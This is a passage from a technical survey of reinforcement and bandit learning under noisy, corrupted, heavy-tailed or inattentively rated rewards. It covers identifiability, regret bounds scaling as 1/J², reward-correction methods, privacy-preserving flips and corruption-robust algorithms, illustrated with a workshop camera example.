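All these cases come down to one question: could two worlds with different best policies produce the same observations? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formal version. Write obs(R) for everything the learner would observe, given unlimited data, if the true reward function were R, and best(R) for the policy that is optimal under R. The data are sufficient if, for every alternative R′,

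obs(R′) = obs(R) implies best(R′) = best(R).

When the reward may be corrupt, the comparison must cover every combination of true rewards and corruption that the designer cannot rule out.

The condition concerns policies because a learner can often find the best policy without knowing the true rewards. For example, if doubling every reward leaves the observations unchanged, the learner will never discover the right scale, but the best policy is the same on either scale. Everitt and colleagues give a two-state example. All rewards are 0 or 1, the learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and at most one state is corrupt. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The learner cannot find out which, but staying in the second state is optimal in all three cases. If both states may be corrupt, (1, 0) is also possible, and the condition fails.

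In work on missing rewards, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*) call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that fits the observations, and unsolvable otherwise. A problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of these reward functions. Unrestricted corruption makes a problem hopeless, because every reward function then fits the observations.

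For unsolvable problems, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) recommends assuming the worst about any reward that the learner can never see. In the paper's illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the learner never sees which. The cautious choice is therefore the gold. This works because the learner knows which reward is missing and the paper assumes that the rewards it does see are true. When rewards are corrupted, neither condition holds. In the example with states A to E, any of the five could have a true reward of 0.2, so assuming the worst about each gives the learner no reason to prefer one to another.

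An agent can sometimes do well on a problem that fails the test by assuming that rewards follow a regular pattern, but that assumption can be wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated a plant-watering robot that could see its rewards in some situations and not in others. A neural network trained to predict the visible rewards also filled in the missing ones, and the robot performed almost optimally on tasks that are formally unsolvable. In other tasks, the network extended the pattern to cases where it didn't hold, and the robot behaved badly.

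A designer could apply the test to the workshop camera with the loose cable, which passes 45% of the parts from A and 52% of those from B when their true rates of sound parts are 50% and 60%. In a second possible world, A's true rate is still 50% but B's is only 40%, and the camera passes 80% of defective parts and rejects 90% of sound ones. It again passes 45% of the parts from A and 52% of those from B. A learner can't distinguish these worlds however many camera results it sees, and B is the better setting only in the first. If the learner has to allow for both, it will lose at least 0.05 sound parts per trial in one of them, or 50 in a run of 1,000.

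If the designer knows that the camera is better than chance (Youden's index J is above zero), they can rule out the second world. The learner can then find the better setting from the verdicts alone, without knowing either error rate. If the designer isn't sure, they can show the camera ten parts known to be defective. The camera should pass about one of them in the first world, where its false positive rate is 10%, and about eight in the second.

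## How random reward noise raises the number of trials needed

A learner can still find the better setting despite the workshop camera's random errors, as long as Youden's index J is above zero, but it needs more parts than it would with a perfect camera. The number of extra parts depends mainly on J.

### The 1/J² rule

In the two-world argument, the two settings succeed with probability ½ and ½ + Δ. If the verifier flips passes and failures at the same rate, it reports success with probability ½ and ½ + JΔ, so the gap used in the proof changes from Δ to JΔ.

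1. The divergence between the records of T trials is at most 4J²Δ²T, where it used to be 4Δ²T.
2. The probability that the learner picks a given setting can therefore differ between the worlds by at most JΔ√(2T). The proof can now use a larger gap, Δ = 1/(J√(8T)), and still keep this difference at ½.
3. A mistake costs Δ as before, because regret counts true reward. In at least one world the regret is therefore ΔT/4 or more, which is about √T/(11J).

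The same substitution in the proof for K arms raises the unavoidable regret from order √(KT) to order √(KT)/J, provided T is larger than roughly K/J². In shorter runs the learner may do little better than guessing, so its regret can grow in proportion to T.

Telling two options apart takes about 1/(J²Δ²) trials instead of 1/Δ². The table applies this to two settings, one that makes 60% sound parts and one that makes 50%. It gives the minimum number of parts needed for an error probability of 1% in both worlds.

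| J | FPR and FNR | Apparent gap | Parts needed | Trials compared with J = 1 | Worst-case regret compared with J = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.06 | 450 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.02 | 4,000 | 25 times | 5 times |

The camera with the loose cable has a J of 0.7, which raises the minimum from 160 parts to about 330.

The last two columns differ because the worst case is a different problem at each noise level. If the gap is fixed, the learner has to try the worse arm 1/J² times as often before ruling it out, and its regret rises by the same factor. In the worst case, the gap is just too small for the learner to detect in T trials. Noise makes that gap 1/J times as large, so each mistake adds 1/J times as much regret. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar role for J in the training of language models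 and tests it on programming tasks.

The J² rule assumes that the clean rewards already vary at random. If one setting always makes sound parts and the other always makes defective ones, a single part is enough with a perfect camera. With a J of 0.2 the learner needs at least 40 parts, so the increase is at least 40-fold rather than 25-fold. Noise that averages out to zero can have a much larger effect. Suppose a setting's quality score is either always 0.50 or always 0.51. One clean score is enough to tell which. If the camera adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner needs at least 640 scores to reach the same 1% error. But if the parts already vary that much, the camera's noise only doubles the variance, which doubles the number of scores needed.

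### When success is rare

J measures how much a gap shrinks, but the difficulty of seeing a gap also depends on how much the observed rewards vary. Write q for the observed success rate, FPR + J · (true success rate). For a small gap, the number of trials needed per nat of divergence is about

2q(1 − q) / (J²Δ²).

Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and an error probability of 1% requires about 3.2 nats. The variance of an observed pass or fail is q(1 − q). It hardly changes when q moves from 0.5 to 0.45, so the 1/J² rule works for the workshop. When success is rare, the variance without noise is tiny, and a few false positives can make it many times larger.

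Suppose a learner is trying a new approach to a hard problem, and the approach succeeds either never or 1% of the time. The table shows how many failed attempts it takes to rule out the 1% success rate with each of three verifiers.

| FPR | FNR | J | Observed success rate if the true rate is 0% or 1% | Trials per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.90 | 0% or 0.90% | 110 |
| 0% | 15% | 0.85 | 0% or 0.85% | 120 |
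| 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 5% or 5.85% | 1,450 |

The quadratic approximation above gives about 1,300 for the last row. By either figure, the number of trials needed differs by a factor of more than ten between two verifiers with the same J. The difference is larger if the approach does work. With no false positives, a single pass proves that it works, while with 5% false positives the learner still needs about 1,400 trials per nat, because most passes are false. When success is almost certain, false negatives raise the number of trials more than false positives do.

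Some real signals have errors of the harmless kind. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) describes advertising systems that report only clicks. Every reported click is genuine, but when no click is reported, the user may have ignored the advertisement or the network may have lost the message. Losing one click in ten raises the number of trials needed by about 11%, even if very few users click.

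### How many bits a reward carries

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One pass or fail therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the learner can already guess the result. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information in a clean verdict is the entropy

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

A verdict gives at most 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A learner that sees the correct answer instead can gain far more. If it had given that answer a probability of 1%, it gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The limit on a verdict doesn't depend on how much work went into the attempt, so a language model that writes tens of thousands of words before a checker marks its answer still receives at most 1 bit.

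Flips reduce this further, because part of what the learner sees is now the verifier's own randomness. The information that an observed reward carries about the true one is

H(q) − p · H(FNR) − (1 − p) · H(FPR).

If half of the attempts succeed and the two error rates are equal, each verdict provides 1 bit of information about whether the attempt succeeded at J = 1, 0.28 bits at J = 0.6 and 0.03 bits at J = 0.2. At J = 0 it provides none, even though the verdicts look like coin tosses and so have an entropy of 1 bit each.

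Most of this information concerns the part just made, and only a little indicates which setting is better. If a setting is equally likely to make 50% or 60% sound parts, one clean verdict carries about 0.0073 bits about which rate applies. With the loose cable, it carries 0.0035 bits, lower by a factor of J². By the data-processing inequality, the learner cannot recover the lost information by processing the verdicts.

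### Correcting the reward when the flip rates are known

What the learner can remove is the bias. For a reward of 0 or 1, define

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) adapted this correction from work on mislabelled data. With the loose cable, a pass counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejection as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A sound part passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A defective part passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.

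For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues put the probability of observing each level, given each true level, into a confusion matrix and multiply the list of reward levels by the matrix's inverse. With two levels, the determinant of the matrix is J, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so the correction is undefined when J is zero.

A learner that only has to rank the workshop's settings doesn't need the correction, because the flips leave the order unchanged. The correction matters when the learner must also consider the size of the reward. Suppose setting B uses extra electricity worth 0.08 sound parts per trial. B's true advantage of 0.10 exceeds the value of the electricity, but its apparent advantage of 0.07 does not, so an uncorrected learner would wrongly choose A. In tasks whose length depends on the learner's actions, the FPR also acts as a small bonus for every extra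 step, which favours prolonging the task.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the optimal policy when it uses the corrected reward. A batch version needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. They also tested the method on five Atari games, estimating the confusion matrix during training. It raised the average score of a standard learning algorithm by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. In a few cases the learner did better than one trained on true rewards, perhaps because the noise made it explore more.

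The price of removing the bias is variance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out exactly how much the correction adds. For a true success rate p,

variance of corrected reward = p(1 − p) + [ p · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) · FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J².

The first term is the variance of the clean reward. For setting B with the loose cable, the total is 0.51, while the clean variance is 0.24. False positives add the most variance when success is rare, because their term has a weight of 1 − p. At a 1% success rate and an FNR of 10%, the variance rises from 0.010 to 0.011 with no false positives, and to 0.076 with an FPR of 5%. When the variance is too high, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the raw and corrected rewards, which introduces some bias but makes learning steadier.

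Some algorithms cancel the correction. GRPO, a common method for training language models, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the reward by 1/J and shifting it therefore has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues instead use the formula above to subtract the extra variance, estimate the clean standard deviation, and divide by that.

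All of this requires knowing the flip rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them without knowing any true rewards, by treating the majority verdict for each state and action as the truth and counting how often other verdicts differ from it. The method works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies. In the workshop it does vary, and a learner that sees 52% of parts pass can't tell how much of the variation comes from the machine rather than the camera.

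The alternative is to test the verifier on examples with known answers, which also takes more examples as J falls. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a bound by which about 876/J² correct examples and as many incorrect ones are enough to estimate J to within 10%, with 95% confidence. That is 1,800 of each for the loose cable and 22,000 of each at J = 0.2. They set aside a fifth of a collection of 7,473 school mathematics problems, which gave them 747 examples of each kind. With that many, the bound limits the relative error to 24% for the reward model they tested with J of about 0.46, and to 18% for the one with J of about 0.59.

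### Flip rates that differ between arms

If a verifier is more accurate on some arms than on others, the arm with the highest observed average reward may not be the best one. Gajane and colleagues study bandits in which each arm has its own corruption function that maps the arm's true average reward to the average the learner observes. The learner knows these functions but not the true averages.

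In one simulation, the best of ten arms has a true success rate of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.8. Noise flips 40% of the rewards from the best arm and 10% of the rewards from the others, so the best arm appears to succeed 58% of the time and the others 74%. A learner that doesn't correct for the flips settles on a worse arm and loses an average of 0.1 reward per trial, or nearly 10,000 over 100,000 trials.

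A learner that knows the corruption functions can ask a better question. If one of the nine arms were really as good as the best, its observed rate would be 82%. The arm in fact shows 74%, and the difference between these two numbers is the evidence against it. Gajane and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound of Lai and Robbins to this case. Under the same condition on the algorithm, the regret must eventually reach at least

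ln T · Σₐ Δₐ / KL(observed rate of arm a, rate it would show if it were as good as the best).

Two algorithms from the same paper attain this bound. In the simulation, the bound is about 46 ln T, or 530 at 100,000 trials, compared with about 20 ln T for clean rewards. For random flips, each term is at most of order ln T/(Δₐ · Jₐ²), where Jₐ is the index for the worse arm a. The noise on the best arm doesn't appear in the formula because the learner tries that arm often enough to learn its value despite the noise.

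These algorithms work only if each corruption function always rises or always falls. If a function rises and then falls, a mediocre arm can have the same observed rate as it would if it were the best, and no number of trials can distinguish the two cases.

### Flips that protect privacy

People sometimes add this kind of noise on purpose. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for asking embarrassing questions in surveys. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and uses a second toss to pick the answer if it lands tails. A quarter of the answers are false, so J is ½ and the survey needs about four times as many respondents, but nobody can be sure of any individual's true answer.

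Local differential privacy makes this protection precise. It requires that no report be more than ρ times as likely under one true answer as under another. (The literature writes ρ as e raised to a privacy parameter.) In the coin example, a "yes" has a probability of 75% if it is true and 25% if it is false, so ρ is 3. Gajane and colleagues show that the most informative flips allowed for a given ρ have

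J = (ρ − 1) / (ρ + 1).

Results about private bandits therefore also apply to random flips. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that flips of this kind multiply the main term in the regret bound for UCB by ((ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1))², which equals 1/J². UCB's worst-case regret is then of order √(KT ln T)/ln ρ. *Privacy in Multi-armed Bandits* (Basu, Dimitrakakis and Tossou, 2019) proves that no algorithm can do better than order √(KT)/(ρ − 1). When privacy is strict, ρ is close to 1, and both ln ρ and ρ − 1 are close to 2J. Both results are then of order √(KT)/J, except for an extra factor of √(ln T) in the first.

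Ren and colleagues also consider adding random amounts to the rewards instead of flipping them. At ρ = 3, their bound for added noise is 21 times the noise-free bound, compared with 4 times for flipped rewards. The learner can therefore need very different amounts of data for the same degree of privacy, depending on the type of noise.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Rewards between 0 and 1 and normally distributed noise both have limited variance. Other rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are so common that an average settles slowly. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives network traffic and the prices of financial assets as examples.

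Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, found that the usual order of regret needs only a finite variance, if the learner estimates averages carefully. When the variance is infinite, the regret depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose that the average of |reward|^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. The unavoidable worst-case regret is then of order

K^(1 − 1/α) · T^(1/α).

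At α = 2 this is √(KT). At α = 1.5, with ten arms and a million trials, it is about 21,500 instead of 3,160. Quadrupling the number of trials then reduces the loss per trial by a factor of only 1.6, where it would normally halve it. (The minimum that Bubeck and colleagues prove is 1% of the formula, so these figures give only the scale.)

The proof uses arms that rarely pay a large prize. For α = 1.5, one such arm pays 100 once in 1,000 trials on average and another pays 100 once in 2,000, so their average rewards are 0.10 and 0.05. The learner finds out almost nothing until a prize arrives, so it needs about 6,500 trials to gain each nat of information for telling the arms apart. It would need about 200 trials per nat for two coins whose average rewards are centered on ½ and differ by the same 0.05.

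One extreme reward can dominate an ordinary average, so Bubeck and colleagues replace the average with one of several alternatives. The truncated mean ignores rewards above a limit, which rises with the number of trials so that even very large rewards eventually count. The median of means divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. For example, the rewards 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 200 have an average of 24, but blocks of three have averages of 2, 2.3 and 67.7, so the median of means is 2.3. Both estimators rely on the extreme values being genuine draws from a fixed distribution, and values inserted by an adversary need a separate analysis.

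The 2012 algorithm needs to know α and an upper limit on the average of |reward|^α. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) removes this requirement by using a resampled median of means, but this adds a logarithmic factor to the regret bound. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards*, prove that on some problems the 2012 algorithm's regret exceeds the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, whichever of its estimators it uses.

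Heavy tails increase regret more in larger problems. In a linear bandit, the average reward of an action is a weighted sum of d known features. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret of order d^(2 − 2/α) · T^(1/α), which exceeds the rate for an ordinary bandit with d arms. In problems with states, Chen and colleagues obtain regret of order T^(1/α) + √T, where the √T comes from learning how the states change. Their algorithm achieves this even if the loss distribution varies over time. If the distribution stays fixed, its regret grows only as (ln T)².

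### Comparisons by inattentive people

Many reward signals for language models come from people who read two responses and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of choosing the first response depends only on the difference Δ between the two true rewards. It treats an even split of votes as a sign that the responses are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two quantities to the model:

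probability of choosing the first response = σ(η + βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

η stands for the rater's habits, such as favouring whichever response comes first, and β measures how much attention the rater pays to what matters. Setting β = 1 and η = 0 gives the standard model.

If β and η are both zero, each vote is a fair coin toss, so it has maximum entropy and carries no information about the reward. This can happen even if one response is much better, for instance if it is correct and the other is equally fluent but contains a subtle error. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close."

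Votes with a small positive β carry some information, in an amount roughly proportional to β². With η = 0, a rater who compares two responses whose rewards differ by δ behaves like a verifier with equal error rates and J = tanh(βδ/2), which is roughly βδ/2 when attention is low. By the 1/J² rule, the learner then needs on the order of 1/(β²δ²) votes, which agrees with the lower bound that Xing proves. When the rewards differ by 1, a fully attentive rater chooses the better response 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 does so 52.5% of the time. To identify the better response with a 1% chance of error, a learner needs at least 5 votes from fully attentive raters or at least 385 from raters with β = 0.1.

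These numbers apply only if the learner knows β. If it doesn't, a split of 52.5% to 47.5% could come from a reward difference of 1 with β = 0.1, or from a difference of 0.1 with β = 1. More votes of the same kind improve the estimate of the product βΔ, but they can't determine β and Δ separately. If η is also unknown, any set of rewards can fit the votes.

Xing extends the analysis to learners that choose their questions as they go and must identify one reward function out of many. These learners are limited by the total information in the votes, which grows with the sum of the β² values. Ten thousand votes at β = 0.1 therefore carry roughly as much information as a hundred at β = 1. If giving raters twice as long doubled their attention, each vote would be about four times as informative, so fewer, slower comparisons would yield more information in the same total time.

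When raters pay more attention to some comparisons than others, their random errors can also produce a ranking error that more votes don't fix. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair receives the same number of votes, B wins more votes in total than A, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first however many votes raters cast.

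The model predicts that votes will contain cycles that no single scale of rewards can explain. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, weighted by how often each pair of language models was compared. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The effect is statistically clear but small, and inattention is only one possible cause. Combining votes from people with different preferences, or on different kinds of question, can also produce cycles.

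## How much a limited amount of corruption costs

Random errors at fixed rates slow a learner down but leave the better option looking better. An adversary can choose errors that make two options look the same, and more trials don't help until its budget runs out. The budget is written C for a strong adversary, which sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward, and C∞ for a weak one, which doesn't.

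### Why a budget of C forces a loss of order C

Suppose a machine has two settings, A and B. In World 1, A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0. In World 2, these rewards are swapped. In both worlds, the adversary replaces every reward with ½ until its budget of C runs out. Each replacement uses up ½ by either measure, so the budget lasts for 2C trials. During those trials the learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it chooses A as often in one world as in the other. Every trial is a mistake in exactly one of the worlds, so the two regrets add up to 2C, and at least one of them must be C or more. The bound still holds if the learner knows C, because it still can't tell which world it is in. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* gives a similar argument with a bound of C/2.

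The gap between the settings cancels out of the bound. If their rewards differ by Δ, the adversary needs to move each one by only Δ/2 to make them match. The budget then lasts for 2C/Δ trials, but each mistake loses Δ in reward, so the bound is still C if the run is long enough.

A strong adversary can do more damage when there are many arms. Wang and colleagues consider K worlds, in each of which a different arm is good and the others give nothing. Whenever the learner uses the good arm, the adversary changes its reward to 0. If that reward is 1, the adversary can do this C times, and it uses none of its budget while the learner tries other arms. The learner must therefore use the good arm more than C times to discover it, without knowing in advance which arm it is. If it tests the arms one after another, it uses C trials on each bad arm before the good one. This averages (K − 1)C/2 trials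 over the K worlds, and no other order of testing does better. With ten arms and a budget of 1,000, the learner loses at least 4,500 in reward in some world. A weak adversary would have to change the good arm's reward on every trial, so it would exhaust its budget after C∞ trials.

### A matching guarantee against weak adversaries

Exp3 keeps its regret on the observed rewards to order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, no matter how a weak adversary changes them. The true regret can exceed this by at most 2C∞, because corruption lowers the best arm's observed total by at most C∞ and raises the learner's by at most C∞. The true regret is therefore at most of order √(KT) + 2C∞, up to the same logarithmic factor. This bound is close to the best possible, since no learner can guarantee a regret below C∞.

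Replacing C∞ with C would give an upper bound of √(KT) + 2C, which is below Wang and colleagues' lower bound when there are ten arms and C is large. The replacement is invalid because Exp3's guarantee requires the adversary to fix the rewards before the learner draws an arm, and a strong adversary sets them afterwards.

### A fixed budget and a fixed fraction

The table compares a corruption budget of 1,000 with corruption of 1% of trials, assuming ten arms and rewards between 0 and 1. It omits constants and logarithms from the √(KT) term.

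| Trials | Corruption | C∞ | √(KT) + 2C∞ | Loss per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Fixed budget | 1,000 | 5,160 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 1% of trials | 10,000 | 23,200 | 0.023 |
| 100 million | Fixed budget | 1,000 | 33,600 | 0.0003 |
| 100 million | 1% of trials | 1,000,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.020 |

With a fixed corruption budget, the loss per trial shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. But if the budget is a fixed fraction of T, the lower bound of C∞ stays at 0.01 per trial however long the run is.

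The loss persists even if the adversary can't choose which trials to corrupt. Gupta and colleagues point out that corrupting each trial with probability η has the same effect as shifting each arm's average by up to η, so the regret is of order ηT plus the usual amount. More data make the estimate of the shifted average more precise but don't reveal the shift. At η = 1%, two arms whose success rates differ by one percentage point can produce identical data. The learner then loses about 0.005 per trial in one of two possible worlds, or 5,000 over a million trials.

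### Why efficient learners are easy to fool

Elimination is a common way to keep regret low when rewards are clean. The learner tries all remaining arms in turn and calculates a confidence interval for each arm's average reward. If one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops the lower arm permanently.

Suppose the learner in the workshop plans a million trials, where setting A makes 50% sound parts and setting B makes 60%. After n uses of a setting, a typical interval extends √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) on either side of the average, where δ is the accepted probability of error. If δ is 1% and the adversary reports every part from B as defective, the learner drops B after about 320 uses. The adversary has then changed only about 190 rewards, because the other parts really were defective. The learner uses A for the rest of the run and makes almost 100,000 fewer sound parts than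 it would have with B.

UCB has the same weakness because it also relies on a small number of early trials. Wang and colleagues, adapting earlier work, state that for any learner whose regret on clean rewards is R, a strong adversary with a budget of order R can make the learner's regret grow in proportion to T.

A learner with low regret rarely tries the arm that looks worse. If arm A is better by Δ and no rewards are corrupted, a learner with regret R uses arm B only about R/Δ times. If B is instead better by Δ, but an adversary lowers its reward by 2Δ each time the learner uses it, the data look the same, so the learner again uses B only about R/Δ times. The adversary therefore lowers rewards by a total of about 2R, yet the learner chooses the wrong arm on nearly every trial. If R grows only as log T, where T is the number of trials, so does the total corruption needed.

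Corruption can cause high regret even when the learner is judged by the observed reward instead of the true reward. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* proves that any learner with logarithmic regret on clean two-arm problems can have regret of order C∞ on the observed reward. Exp3 avoids this by exploring more, so its regret on clean rewards is higher.

### Robust elimination

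The simplest repair is to widen the confidence intervals. A total change of C, spread over n uses of an arm, can shift its average by at most C/n, so the half-width becomes

√( ln(2KT/δ) / n ) + C/n.

In the workshop, setting C to 190 raises the half-width after 320 uses of B from 0.25 to about 0.84, and the learner keeps B. Wang and colleagues show that the learner now tries an arm with gap Δ on the order of (ln T)/Δ² + C/Δ times before eliminating it. Each trial adds Δ to the regret, so corruption adds regret of order C per arm and KC across all K arms. This matches their lower bound for strong adversaries. The method needs an upper limit on C, and it delays eliminations even if no corruption occurs.

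Against weak adversaries, *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* removes the need to know the budget by running several copies of elimination at once. On each trial, the learner picks copy ℓ with probability about 2^(−ℓ). A million trials need about 20 copies. If C∞ is 1,000, the tenth copy runs about once in 1,024 trials, so it receives about one unit of corruption on average. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too. Until then, they may keep using a bad arm. As a result, the bound multiplies the usual regret by C∞, when ideally it would only add C∞.

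Gupta and colleagues proved an additive bound for an algorithm called BARBAR, which never permanently drops an arm. It divides the run into epochs of increasing length. In each epoch, it draws arms at random and tries an arm whose estimated gap is Δ a number of times proportional to 1/Δ², up to a limit. It estimates the gaps using only rewards from the previous epoch, so a false reward directly affects only the next epoch's estimates. Corruption adds at most order K·C∞ to the regret.

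BARBAR can actually incur the factor of K. Suppose one arm gives 1, the others give 0, and the adversary reports 0 for the good arm throughout one epoch of length C∞. BARBAR then cannot distinguish the best arm from the others, so it tries every arm about C∞ times in the next epoch. According to Wang and colleagues, later work on weak adversaries reduced the added regret to order C∞.

### When the budget is unknown

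BARBAR and the layered method don't require C∞ as an input, but they rely on the adversary not seeing the learner's random choices. Against a strong adversary, not knowing the budget increases regret. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case starts with a large assumed budget, then halves it in each phase while doubling the phase's length. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(KT) + KC when C is known.

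With ten arms, a million trials and a corruption budget of 100, the known-budget corruption term is 1,000 and the other is 100,000. With a budget of 1,000, the known-budget term is 10,000, but the other exceeds the number of trials, so that bound guarantees nothing.

The square on the corruption budget C is unavoidable for a learner whose regret on clean rewards is of order √T. A strong adversary with a budget of order √T can make such a learner's regret proportional to T. If the guarantee has the form √T + C^β, then (√T)^β must be at least of order T, so β must be at least 2. A learner that accepts more regret on clean rewards could have a smaller β. For example, a clean regret of order T^(2/3) would allow β = 1.5 by this argument, though Wang and colleagues don't show that an algorithm achieves it.

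### A random fraction of arbitrary rewards

Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, replaces a random fraction η of the rewards with arbitrary values. These values can be any size, so the total corruption budget may be infinite. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites by hand and sometimes miscounts badly.

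Their lower bound replaces the gap Δ between two arms with a smaller one,

Δ(1 − η) − 2ησ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards. Take success rates of 55% and 45%, for which σ is about 0.5. If 5% of rewards are false, the gap can shrink from 0.10 to 0.045, and the learner has to try the worse arm about five times as often before ruling it out. At one false reward in eleven, the gap disappears. In general, once Δ falls below 2ση/√(1 − 2η), contamination can make the two arms indistinguishable.

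To limit the effect of false values, Basu and colleagues use Huber's estimator, a compromise between the average and the median. The estimate is the number θ for which the differences between the rewards and θ, each clipped to the range from −β to β, add up to zero. For example, the rewards 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 200 have an average of 24. With β = 2, the first eight differences add up to 16 − 8θ and the last is clipped to 2, so θ = 2.25, and increasing the last reward would not change this estimate.

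When rewards are heavy-tailed but clean, β should grow with the number of observations, like the limit in a truncated mean, but with contamination it has to stay bounded, or the false values will eventually count in full. Basu and colleagues combine the estimator with UCB and prove that regret grows only logarithmically when the gaps are large enough.

The required gap is large. With η = 1% and σ = 0.5, the simplified theorem for symmetric rewards requires a gap of at least 0.16, whereas the lower bound rules out learning only when the gap is below about 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover gaps between these values. The algorithm also needs to know η and each arm's variance.

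Basu and colleagues report that their method kept regret logarithmic in simulations with 3% and 5% contamination, while the regret of Exp3 and two algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards grew linearly. One simulation calls for some caution because no learner could have ranked its two best arms from the rewards alone. Their true success rates were 99% and 97%, but with 3% contamination they appeared to succeed 96.0% and 97.1% of the time, and the same observed rates could have arisen with the true rates swapped. The theory assumes known variances, and the variance of a pass/fail reward nearly determines its success rate. If the simulated learner also knew the variances, that may explain its success.

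### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, the learner can use an action's d features to estimate its reward from those of other actions, so a false reward for one action affects the estimates for many. Up to logarithmic factors, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* gives the best possible worst-case regret as

- d√T + dC against strong adversaries;
- d√T + √d·C∞ against weak ones.

With 25 features, a million trials and a corruption budget of 1,000, the term without corruption is 25,000. A strong adversary adds 25,000 and a weak one adds 5,000.

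The difference between d and √d comes from how the learner estimates rewards. To estimate an action's reward, it multiplies each reward it has received by a weight, then averages the results. The weight depends on the features of the action being estimated and the action that produced the reward. If the learner draws actions from a suitable distribution, called a G-optimal design, the typical weight (its root mean square) is at most √d, but an individual weight can be as large as d. A strong adversary can wait for an action with a large weight and corrupt that reward, while a weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so its changes receive typical weights.

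This works only if the learner chooses actions at random, because C∞ equals C when the adversary can predict the next action. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* proves that every deterministic algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order d√T + dC∞. Earlier elimination methods used the same kind of design but specified only how many times to try each action in a phase, so the order could be predictable. The new algorithm samples independently from the distribution on every trial. At the end of each phase, it drops the actions whose estimates are too low, with a margin that allows for corruption. Setting this margin requires knowledge of the corruption budget.

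Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study algorithms whose regret is logarithmic for clean random rewards and of order √T for arbitrary ones. They find that corruption can add as little as order √C∞, but this must refer to regret on the changed rewards, since true regret of that size would contradict the lower bound of C∞. They asked whether corruption costs little whenever exploration is cheap, and found that it doesn't. In some problems, the learner can identify the best action at a small cost that doesn't depend on the smallest gap Δ. Yet with enough corruption, every learner has regret of at least order

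min( √T, √(C∞/Δ) ).

For a million trials, a budget of 1,000 and a gap of 0.01, this is about 316, ten times √C∞. Zhao and Tan also construct a problem with infinitely many actions where no algorithm can guarantee that the added regret stays within order √C∞. When C∞ is about √T, the unavoidable regret in that problem is of order C∞^(2/3).

### Problems with several states

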